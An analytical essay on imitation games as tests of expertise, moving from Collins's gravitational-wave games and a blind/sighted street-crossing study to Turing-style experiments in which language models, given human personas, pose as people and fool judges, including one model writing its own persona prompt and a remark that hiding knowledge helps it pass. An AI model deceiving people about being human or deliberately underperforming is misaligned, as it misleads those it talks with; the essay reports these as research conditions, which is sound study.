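In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes a game that tested him alone on a scientific specialty. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist in that field, through a go-between who hid which player was which. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one player was Collins. Seven could not tell which player was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

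By the formula above, the identification ratio was (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22. Two judges guessing at random would both have chosen Collins a quarter of the time, so their verdicts alone are weak evidence. The other seven judges, all specialists, provide stronger evidence because they could not tell from seven answers which player was the physicist. But all nine judges read the same pair of transcripts, so if the physicist who played against Collins happened to write brief or careless answers, every judge would have had the same difficulty.

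Some retellings make the result more dramatic. Back of Mind's *faking versus making*, for example, says that all but one of the judges chose Collins. *Nature* reported the game in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and Collins objected to the suggestion that it was a hoax. He regards the game as showing that he understood the physics.

Collins and Evans acknowledge that the game had several restrictions. They banned questions involving mathematics or algebra, and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. All these rules helped Collins, but those on personal questions and style are easy to defend, because a judge who recognised a sociologist's prose, or caught him inventing a supervisor, would have learned nothing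 about Collins's grasp of detectors.

The ban on mathematics is harder to justify. Collins and Evans argue that physicists do not calculate in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many do not need mathematics at all. The reviewer for Physics World doubted this and asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who told him that mathematics was central to his work. The written format did not require the ban either, since a player could have typed a short derivation as easily as a paragraph of explanation. The game supports the claim that Collins could discuss the physics as a physicist would when no one used equations. If equations count as language, it does not show that he would have passed every test conducted in language alone.

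### The second gravitational-wave game

By 2015 Collins was attending about one gravitational-wave meeting a year, and he suspected that his expertise had faded, so he arranged another test. A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, which asked for explanations. One asked why a proposed detector should be underground and very cold, and another asked whether analysts could separate two signals that arrived a second apart.

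This time Collins compared himself with a larger group, made up of three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers scored all 72 answers, presented in random order, from 1 point ("does not know GW physics") to 4 points ("knows GW physics"), so each person's total could range from 8 to 32. This was closer to an anonymously marked exam than to the three-player game, because no marker had to choose between a pair of players. The table gives the average totals.

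| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

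The specialists placed Collins just below their colleagues and well above the astronomers. The astronomer who did best worked in experimental astronomy, had heard talks by gravitational-wave researchers, and had read papers in the field while on review committees. The Physics World reviewer also objected that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass an imitation game. The scores are evidence against this where refereeing depends on answering conceptual questions. They don't show who would be better at finding a mistake in a paper's calculations, where a general training in physics should help more.

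The marks also depended heavily on who gave them. The two social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could hardly tell a specialist from anyone else. Collins later asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 points and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins found this puzzling and suspected that differences in style played a part. The other physicist's marks were close to random, between 17 and 19 for every group. With so few markers, these results only hint that even a scientist needs to know the particular specialty to judge the answers well.

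Collins had given himself 28 points and the specialists only 23, so he went back over the answers he had marked down. On the question about the underground detector, he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. He had written that the main reason for going underground was to escape the small changes in gravity caused when wind altered the density of the air around the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier. Physicists had since concluded that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground caused more serious changes in gravity. Collins had missed the new view because he was no longer mixing with the people who were discussing it.

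The physicists' marks barely reflected this decline, and Collins thought his score of 25 understated it. When the first detected gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, he saved 104 of the physicists' emails from two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. He could follow the technical content, but he often could not tell how seriously to take it, because he did not know who was writing or why. He calls the ability he had lost *domain-specific discrimination*, and the questions did not test it. A short conversation could bring him up to date on a technical point, but he thinks it takes years to learn whose opinion carries weight.

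### Crossing the street

Arsal and colleagues adapted the game for experiments in cognitive psychology. In the original, each judge makes up their own questions, so some pretenders face harder questions than others. The judge also compares two answers, so a weak answer from the non-pretender can make the pretender look better. Some participants play several roles, but Collins and Evans had analysed the verdicts as if they were independent. Arsal and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same task, showed judges one answer at a time and kept speakers and judges separate.

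The speakers were eight blind and eight sighted people. Seven of the blind speakers had been blind from birth and the eighth since the age of three, though several could make out hand movements or had very low vision. The sighted speakers all said they did not often socialise with blind or visually impaired people. Each speaker imagined reaching a junction with traffic lights and described aloud how they would cross, including the cues they would use. They did this once as themselves and once as a member of the other group, which produced 32 descriptions.

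In the samples that Arsal and colleagues print, a blind speaker describing a real crossing explains how the sound of traffic on the parallel street affects walking speed, how the shape of the kerb helps a guide dog line up, and why it helps to wave at drivers who might turn. A sighted speaker pretending to be blind also mentions the sound of traffic, then dwells on beeping signals and audible countdowns. A blind speaker pretending to be sighted talks about watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver who is turning right.

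The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who did not often socialise with blind people, and 39 sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. All 221 read or listened to the 32 descriptions and decided whether each was genuine or an imitation. Of their 7,072 decisions, 4,206 (59%) were correct.

A percentage of this kind mixes the ability to tell the two apart with any leaning towards one reply. A judge who calls everything genuine will recognise every genuine description and miss every imitation. Arsal and colleagues separated the two by estimating *sensitivity*, written d′:

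d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of genuine descriptions a judge calls genuine, and F is the share of imitations the judge calls genuine. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If the judge accepts imitations as often as genuine descriptions, H equals F and d′ is 0.

For a judge with no leaning either way, the proportion of correct decisions is Φ(d′/2), where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. The blind judges' d′ in the identify condition was 0.937, so such a judge would be right in

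Φ(0.937/2) ≈ 0.68

or 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The table lists every result with its 95% confidence interval and the same conversion.

| Judges | d′ in the identify condition (sighted pretenders) | Percent correct if unbiased | d′ in the chance condition (blind pretenders) | Percent correct if unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.937 (0.613 to 1.261) | 68 | 0.244 (−0.081 to 0.569) | 55 |
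| Mobility specialists | 0.678 (0.351 to 1.005) | 63 | 0.398 (0.066 to 0.731) | 58 |
| Sighted | 0.441 (0.150 to 0.733) | 59 | 0.668 (0.374 to 0.961) | 63 |

The actual judges tended to call descriptions genuine. A judge who had the average tendency but could not tell which descriptions were genuine would have accepted about 62% of them.

As Arsal and colleagues had predicted, blind judges could tell blind speakers from sighted pretenders, and did so significantly better than sighted judges. The mobility specialists scored between the two, but despite their average of 13 years in the profession, their advantage over the other sighted judges was not statistically significant. Arsal and colleagues tested only the specialists' ability to judge, not whether they could pass as blind themselves.

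Results in the chance condition did not match the prediction. Sighted judges caught blind pretenders well above chance, with a d′ of 0.668, and so did the mobility specialists. Only the blind judges did not clearly beat chance, and their interval extends to a d′ equivalent to 61% correct. Each group was best at catching people who imitated its own members, which suggests that the judges drew on their own experience. The blind judges' written reasons also suggest this. When these judges correctly recognised a blind speaker, they used more words of comparison and certainty than the other judges did.

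Arsal and colleagues suggest that the blind speakers failed because they had never been able to see. A sighted person can close their eyes and get some idea of crossing a road without sight, but a person blind from birth cannot do the reverse. This explanation is close to Dreyfus's view that understanding a practice depends on being able to do it, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier games, in which blind players talked convincingly about things they had never seen.

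Part of the disagreement may come from the task. A player in the original game answers particular questions, while Arsal's speakers had to decide what to mention. A blind person could know the answer to any question about crossing a road by sight and still leave out what a sighted person would mention first, or include something a sighted person would take for granted. However, Arsal and colleagues note that judges in the original game can ask follow-up questions, which should make pretenders easier to catch. Their own judges caught the blind pretenders without follow-up questions.

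The speakers also differed in age. The blind speakers averaged 47 years old and the sighted speakers 27, while the sighted judges were mostly students and averaged 21. Every comparison paired a genuine description from one group with an imitation from the other, so a student could have done better than chance by recognising how people nearer their own age talk, without noticing anything about sight. Genuine descriptions by blind speakers averaged 338 words and sighted imitations of them 184, so a judge could also have used length as a clue in the identify condition. This would not have worked in the chance condition, where genuine descriptions averaged 85 words and imitations 77.

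Arsal and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses. The blind speakers always spoke as themselves first, and the sighted speakers always pretended first. The researchers used a single yes-or-no question to measure how much contact the sighted participants had with blind people. They also had no earlier data to estimate how many participants they needed.

The effects are much smaller than the gap between 86% and 13%, partly because judging one description at a time is harder than comparing two. Under the usual assumptions, a judge who saw a genuine description and an imitation side by side would be right with probability Φ(d′/√2). This probability is 75% for blind judges facing sighted pretenders and 68% for sighted judges facing blind ones. The difference is in the direction Collins and Evans would expect, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The street-crossing experiment supports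 their theory somewhat in the identify condition and very little in the chance condition.

### Groups and individuals

Most later games have compared groups. Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2020) used one with 20 active Christians and 19 nonreligious people in Finland to study how people tell members from outsiders in conversation. Collins reports that in South Africa, white players understood black people much better than black players understood white people. Others had argued the opposite about the United States, and he suggested that changing power relations might help explain the South African result.

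Evans and colleagues ran the largest set of games described here, on Christianity in seven European countries. They expected nonreligious people to pass as Christians more easily in Poland and Italy, where most people say that religion is important to them, than in more secular countries. They began with ordinary games between students, then put the same questions to many more nonreligious students online, so that a few sets of good questions could serve many pretenders. New Christian judges compared these answers with those of the original Christian players. The comparison between countries took the place of a chance condition.

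The pass rate was above 90% in Palermo and Wrocław, mostly between 50% and 75% in Cardiff, Helsinki, Budapest and Trondheim, and only 24% in Rotterdam. Evans and colleagues returned to five of the cities about a year later to see whether the results would hold. They got similar results in Cardiff, Helsinki and Rotterdam, though Rotterdam's pass rate fell to 17%. In Budapest an unexpectedly high first result dropped to 59%, and in Trondheim the second result was unexpectedly low.

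The broad pattern fits the theory, but the researchers used a good deal of judgement in interpreting the results. They had predicted two groups of countries and settled on three after seeing the results. They treated the first Budapest figure as an outlier, and in Trondheim gave more weight to the figure that matched their expectations. They attributed the low Rotterdam figure to the strict Protestant communities nearby, whose members have their own schools and newspaper and mix less with others. That explanation is plausible, and the low figure did recur, but they thought of it only after the first visit. Playing the same game in a Dutch city far from those communities could test it.

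Even a reliable group result is weak evidence about any one member. A pass rate of 50% could mean that every pretender was moderately convincing, or that half were as good as real members and the other half were hopeless. Collins and Evans likewise note that their mostly statistical results do not reveal the capacities of individuals.

The identification ratio is also less reliable when there are few verdicts. If judges guess and are never undecided, its standard error is 1/√n, where n is the number of independent verdicts. The standard error is 0.07 with 200 verdicts, roughly the number of games Collins describes playing in each country. With nine it is 0.33, so guessing alone would often produce a ratio of 0.3 or −0.3. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) describes a plan to play many repeated games in Cardiff to find out how large a sample has to be before the ratio stops changing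 much.

Establishing what one person can do requires different questioners and a comparison with several members of the group, since one physicist may write better answers than another. Adding judges is not enough, because they would still be reading the same few answers. Collins's second test made a stronger comparison than his first. It compared him with three specialists, and the astronomers' lower scores showed that the questions were hard enough to distinguish specialists from capable scientists in a neighbouring field.

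## Imitation games played against language models

A language model can play the pretender in an imitation game with little change to the rules. Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen ran such games in Finland in May 2026 for *Cultural Competence in Context* and scored the model with the sociologists' identification ratio.

The researchers expected the judges to identify the model and registered that prediction before collecting any data. Language models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns also use AI a great deal, so they might recognise its style. In earlier games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

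### The Finnish game

Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment. Each of them judged one game while answering questions in another. Judges typed any question they liked and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. As in the games between people, they gave a verdict and a confidence rating after each round. After at least three rounds, they gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Judges asked an average of about five questions, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

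A researcher who writes a clever character for a model contributes to the model's performance. To reduce this contribution, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model in a few sentences and asked it for a suitable prompt. Its prompt described a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who chats casually, types quickly on a phone and sometimes forgets details or dodges a question. The prompt ruled out lists, textbook structure and constant friendly agreement, and stated that the aim was to seem like a credible ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Matching the length removed an obvious clue, but it also gave the model information that a human pretender would not have.

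Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives an identification ratio of 1/36, or about 0.03. The 178 verdicts on single rounds gave a ratio of −0.02. Segersven and Henttonen counted only the lowest confidence rating as undecided, whereas Evans and Collins count the lowest two, so these ratios are not exactly comparable with those from games between people.

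The model passed by the criterion that the researchers had set in advance, which was that the final ratio should not differ significantly from 0. A criterion of this kind is easier to meet with fewer games. The final verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.97, so if the games are independent, a rough 95% interval for the ratio is

1/36 ± 1.96 × 0.97/√36 ≈ 0.028 ± 0.317

or from about −0.29 to 0.34. If no verdicts were undecided, a ratio of 0.34 would mean that judges were right 67% of the time. The result therefore excludes judges who nearly always catch the model, as blind judges caught sighted pretenders in Collins and Evans's games. It does not exclude judges who are right two times in three. Reducing the margin to 0.1 either way would take about 360 games.

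### Questions that worked and clues that misled

Segersven and Henttonen also sorted the rounds by what each judge had mainly relied on.

| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed limits and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
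| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 rounds they mentioned *puhekieli*, Finnish for spoken or colloquial language, always as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model advised worrying less about what other people think, left out a comma and used "mee", a clipped spoken form of a verb. The judge took the model for the human because of the missing comma and the spoken word forms.

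In games between people, language style had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders seldom mastered a group's way of talking. A language model can easily imitate informal writing, and this one had been prompted to do so. The judges knew how Finns talk but had outdated ideas about what a model could write.

This mistake explains only part of the result. The other 120 rounds had 16 more correct verdicts than wrong ones, or about 0.13 per round, so judges who ignored style did only slightly better than chance. The poor result for language style is statistically clear, but the evidence that the personal and technical approaches helped is much weaker. The two researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 69 of the 178 rounds.

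A ratio near 0 can occur because the model is good at whatever the judges asked about, or because the judges are poor at telling people from machines. The questions also may not have tested the ability an examiner wants to know about, in which case the verdicts carry no information about it. The Finnish experiment had no weaker pretender to show what its judges could detect, but a larger set of experiments in the United States included one.

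### Whether the judges were weak

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then choose which was the person. The first experiments used 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers recruited online, and limited conversations to five minutes. A later experiment used 205 online workers and allowed fifteen minutes.

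Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human and some background information, such as recent news. Others also received a *persona*, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after testing five prompts on seven models. As a check on the judges, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

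Their judges had to choose, so no verdicts were undecided. If a machine wins a share w of its games, the identification ratio is (1 − w) − w, or 1 − 2w. The table uses this formula to put their results on the sociologists' scale.

| Machine | Time limit (minutes) | Games | Share of games in which the judge took the machine for the person | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 254 | 73% | −0.46 |
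| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 | 247 | 56% | −0.12 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 | 123 | 38% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 141 | 36% | 0.28 |
| ELIZA | 5 | 133 | 23% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 | 125 | 21% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 150 | 59% | −0.18 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 | 151 | 56% | −0.12 |
| ELIZA | 15 | 95 | 17% | 0.66 |

The judges correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in 77% of the short games and 83% of the long ones, so they were not just guessing. This makes it harder to attribute the models' success to inattentive judges. Some of the judges who mistook ELIZA for the human did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

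The order of the machines in the table mainly reflects how well each one fits the judge's idea of a person, and has little to do with general competence. GPT-4o could write a program or explain a disease and ELIZA could do neither, yet judges mistook the two for humans about equally often. GPT-4.5 went from losing most of its games to winning most of them when Jones and Bergen added a persona, which changed how it spoke but gave it no new skill in any subject.

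This also explains how a model could seem more human than the people it played against. The people received no advice about how to appear human, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. Students were harder to fool than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. GPT-4.5 with its persona still won 69% of its games against them.

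Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how. The Finnish experiment weakens this point for newer models, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own part from a short description. Published accounts of earlier Turing tests may have helped it, since they had already shown that casual, imperfect writing succeeds.

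### What other judges find in the same conversations

The people in Jones and Bergen's games missed differences that software could find in the transcripts. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) turned the five-minute games into 557 pairs of conversations and asked automated judges which conversation in each pair was between two people. The original human judges had been right on 55% of these pairs, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, reached 89% when given only the witnesses' messages.

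The persona misled the language models as well as the people. The next table separates games where the pretender had a persona from games where it did not.

| Judge | Correct without persona | Correct with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy was about the same with and without a persona. However, it was right in only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, whose replies lack the statistical patterns of a language model's text. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

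These comparisons favour the automated judges in one respect, because the language models that did best were newer than the models they judged and, as Hager and colleagues note, may have seen such models' output in training. The automated judges could not ask their own questions, but they read conversations in which a person had already tried to expose the machine.

GPTZero's success shows that a model's text can pass with human judges and still be distinguishable from a person's. Detection is poor evidence that the model lacks any particular competence, since a detector of this kind would also flag a correct proof or a sound diagnosis if the wording had the right statistical pattern. Replacing weak judges with a good detector therefore makes the test better at identifying who wrote the answers, but no better at measuring competence.

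Speech gives listeners more cues than text does. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine speech systems in English or Chinese, mostly in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds. They mixed these recordings with conversations between people and with scripts read by synthetic voices. By September 2025, 397 listeners had made 2,968 judgements about whether one of the speakers was human, and 73% were correct. No system passed, and listeners mistook the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system.

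Listeners recognised 70% of the human conversations as human and called 16% of the conversations with speech systems human. If we treat them as a single judge, these figures give

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.16) ≈ 1.5

which is well above the 0.94 that blind judges achieved against sighted pretenders in the street-crossing experiment. The tasks differ in many ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

The listeners could not ask questions, and Li and colleagues had removed recordings in which a system revealed what it was. The listeners still did better than the judges in the written games, mainly because of how the systems sounded. When other people rated the recordings on 18 features, the systems came close to humans on logic and on remembering what had been said. They did poorly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they agreed and apologised too much. Listeners also correctly identified 64% of the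 scripts read by synthetic voices, although some of those scripts were lightly edited conversations between people. Listeners can evidently recognise a synthetic voice even when the words came from humans, so the 73% is weak evidence about what the systems understood.

The speech study also tested nine general-purpose AI models as judges. They were right 45% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. Always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, because 288 of the 430 test conversations contained a machine's voice. A judge that Li and colleagues trained for this task, using people's ratings of the 18 features, scored 96%.

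Results differ on whether experience with AI makes people better judges. In the speech study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge about language models nor frequency of chatbot use had a consistent effect. Familiarity may help people more with detecting artificial voices than with detecting artificial writing.

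### Whether the questions reached the competence at issue

In Jones and Bergen's games, 61% of conversations included small talk and half included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The judges seem to have thought that facts and logic would not help them much in identifying the human. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models can draw on so much human writing about both.

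Some of the most accurate verdicts came when judges picked a player as the human because that player did not know something any AI should know. A model therefore does better by hiding its knowledge, and a real expert who answered too well might look like a machine. A game that rewards seeming like an ordinary person can penalise the competence that an examiner wants to measure.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports an early experiment with specialist readers. Researchers gave GPT-3 further training on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

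In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answers to ten questions from among a language model's. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants did little better than guessing. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) gives the blog readers' score as 48% and concludes that people can no longer reliably recognise a language model's writing.

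The experts did better than 51% suggests, because picking the right answer from five is harder than picking it from two. Under the usual assumptions about sensitivity, someone who is right 51% of the time with five options would be right about 77% of the time with two. Even an old model could produce some answers that specialists preferred to the real ones, but overall its answers were clearly distinguishable from them.

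The experts had to recognise Dennett's authorship, which is different from judging philosophical competence. They could accept a weak argument in his style or reject a strong one that he would never have made. Participants also could not ask for a defence of an answer. Extra training on everything a philosopher has written prepares a model well to give a single answer in that philosopher's manner, but the harder part of philosophy is often defending an answer against objections.

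In a pilot study by Segersven and Arminen (2025), *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, rock climbers tried to distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber by asking any question they thought would reveal it. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk but did poorly on bodily experience. According to Segersven and Mannila's *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, it could reproduce climbers' jargon and knowledge but was unconvincing on topics such as fear and the discipline of training.

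This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experience worked badly, and with the Finnish ratio of 0.00 for questions about the physical world, though that figure comes from only 14 rounds. The climbing study's specialist judges may explain the difference. Almost anyone can write acceptably about being afraid, but a climber may know which moments on a route are frightening and how people talk about them afterwards. Improvements in models could also explain it, since the climbing study used an older one. Repeating the climbing game with a current model would help decide between these explanations.

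Everyone involved knew that even a perfect score from the climbers would not show that a model could climb. The same problem is easier to overlook in work people do at a keyboard. Segersven and Mannila quote an exchange from a game between programmers and a model. The judge asked what each player would do when stuck on a programming task. The model listed steps such as checking the error messages and breaking the problem into parts. The human said it depended on the problem, and that after searching for information they would ask a colleague who seemed likely to know. The judge correctly identified the human, partly because problems differ and partly because the other answer read like a list.

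Neither answer showed whether its author could program. Someone who had only worked near programmers could have given the human's reply, and a good programmer could have written the list. The judge could instead have asked both players to find the bug in a piece of code. A correct answer would be evidence of skill but less useful for identifying the human, since current models are good at finding bugs.

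### Whether a model sounds like a member or an outsider

Passing an imitation game against one member of a group also may not show whether a model talks like the group's members or like an outsider's idea of them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models with group members and with outsiders imitating those members.

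The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers instructed the models to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity. For each identity and question, they collected 100 answers from each source. In one of their six measures, a program converted every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lay close together. The researchers then checked whether each of the model's answers lay closer to the nearest member's answer or to the nearest outsider's imitation. They removed words that named the identity, because those words would have made the comparison trivial.

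Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2023 with six measures, giving 24 comparisons per identity for each question. When asked what it is like to have a certain identity in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people, but in only 15 of 48 for white people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rewrite something more positively. People's identities made little difference to their own answers on those tasks.

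The six measures use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 does not amount to 23 separate experiments. They also measure how close lists of numbers are, which is different from a member's verdict in an imitation game. One example shows what the measures may have detected. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. Like the sighted speaker who dwelt on beeping signals in the street-crossing experiment, it gave the disability the prominence that a sighted person might expect it to have.

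Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Writers seldom state their identity when they write about other things, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone describing blind people. To partly test this explanation, they replaced some identity labels with names common in those groups. The models' answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to those of real members of those groups, with some exceptions, but did not fully match them. The names helped less for white men and women.

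The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions, while members of a group disagreed more among themselves. The models' descriptions of life as a non-binary person, for example, often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one participant explained that they used two sets of pronouns. Making GPT-4's word choice more random did not solve this, because its text became incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as the participants'.

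Wang and colleagues expect these problems to persist in newer models that learn from the same kind of text. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because developers have changed both the models and the later stages of training since 2023. A good result in an imitation game would not show that a newer model is free of these problems either. The judge sees only one set of answers from the model, and a pretender who always gives the most typical answer is hard to catch in a single game. Researchers can detect the lack of variety only by asking the model the same question many times and comparing the spread of its answers with that of as many real members.

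## Tests that change a familiar problem or ask for a concept to be used

Judges in an imitation game ask whatever occurs to them, so they may never test the ability that matters. An examiner can choose problems that are hard to answer from memory. Suppose a student has memorised the solution to a textbook problem about two trains. If the examiner changes one train's speed, the memorised number will be wrong. If the examiner replaces the trains with ships and keeps the numbers, the old solution still works, but the student may not recognise that it applies. A student who understands the method should be able to handle both changes.

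The train problem with a new speed is an *altered problem*, which looks familiar but has a different answer. The ship problem is a *disguised problem*, which keeps the original answer but changes the story. Researchers have tried both on language models. Solving an altered problem is good evidence that a model worked out the answer, provided the alteration did not appear in its training text. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have overlooked the change or taken it for a mistake by the person asking.

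### The Monty Hall puzzle, with glass doors and after an apocalypse

Collins and Thorne built their test on a famous puzzle named after the game-show host Monty Hall. A contestant faces three closed boxes, one with a car inside and two with goats, and chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to change to box B. The contestant should accept. If the car is in A, the host could have opened either of the other boxes, so he would open C half the time. If the car is in B, he had to open C. Each box was equally likely to hold the car at the start, so

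P(car in B, given that the host opens C) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

and changing doubles the chance of winning the car.

In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. The contestant could see the car, so no calculation was needed, but ChatGPT still recommended switching doors. It later answered this version correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that either ChatGPT had learned from online discussion of Fraser's version or its developers had corrected the answer by hand.

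Collins then tried a version with ordinary doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they are puzzled by how it did so. The result is also a problem for their explanation, because probably no one had written about this version. The model may have carried over from the glass doors the idea that a visible clue settles the matter, but applying an idea to a case that looks quite different is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

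In the last week of April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the game. A contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the model is asked whether the contestant should change. All 20 models advised changing to B, and Claude replied that "the math remains the same". Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none treated it as a reason to answer differently.

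Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and then asked them the same question. All ten people whose replies they kept raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one, compared with 1/3 for B. One person had the better idea of changing to box C and taking the goat the host had just revealed.

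Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no reason for the choice and two because the respondents had become absorbed in disputing the original solution. Even if we count all four as failures, 10 of 14 people noticed the possible change in value and none of the 20 models did, so the discarded replies do not explain the difference. The models were not all independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

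More importantly, people had just heard the ordinary puzzle and its solution when they were given the same game with an apocalypse added, and anyone in that position would wonder why the researchers had mentioned it. The models received only the new version. Collins and Thorne could have made the comparison fairer by explaining the original to the models first, or by giving some people only the new version.

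The question is also ambiguous because it does not say what the contestant wants. The prize in the Monty Hall game is normally the car, and one respondent pointed out that the usual logic applies if the survivors still want it. The models' answer was therefore defensible, but they overlooked what might matter to a survivor, which most of the people noticed. Two of the ten people, but none of the models, wrongly thought that the two unopened boxes were equally likely to hold a goat.

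### When the original is too well known

Collins and Thorne attribute the failure on the apocalypse puzzle to a lack of writing about it. They also describe *overshadowing*, in which there is so much writing about the original problem that a model gives the standard answer even after a change in wording has made that answer wrong. They take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand, who tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

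The first comes from Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that may or may not trigger its death. Anand changed it so that the cat is already dead when it goes into the box, then asked for the probability that it is alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%. The second is based on the puzzle of a farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. Anand removed the wolf and the cabbage, so the farmer could row straight across with the goat, but GPT-4o gave a complicated solution with return trips.

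These questions make a better test than the apocalypse puzzle because each has an answer that nobody could dispute. But two striking examples from one model show only that the mistake can happen, not how often.

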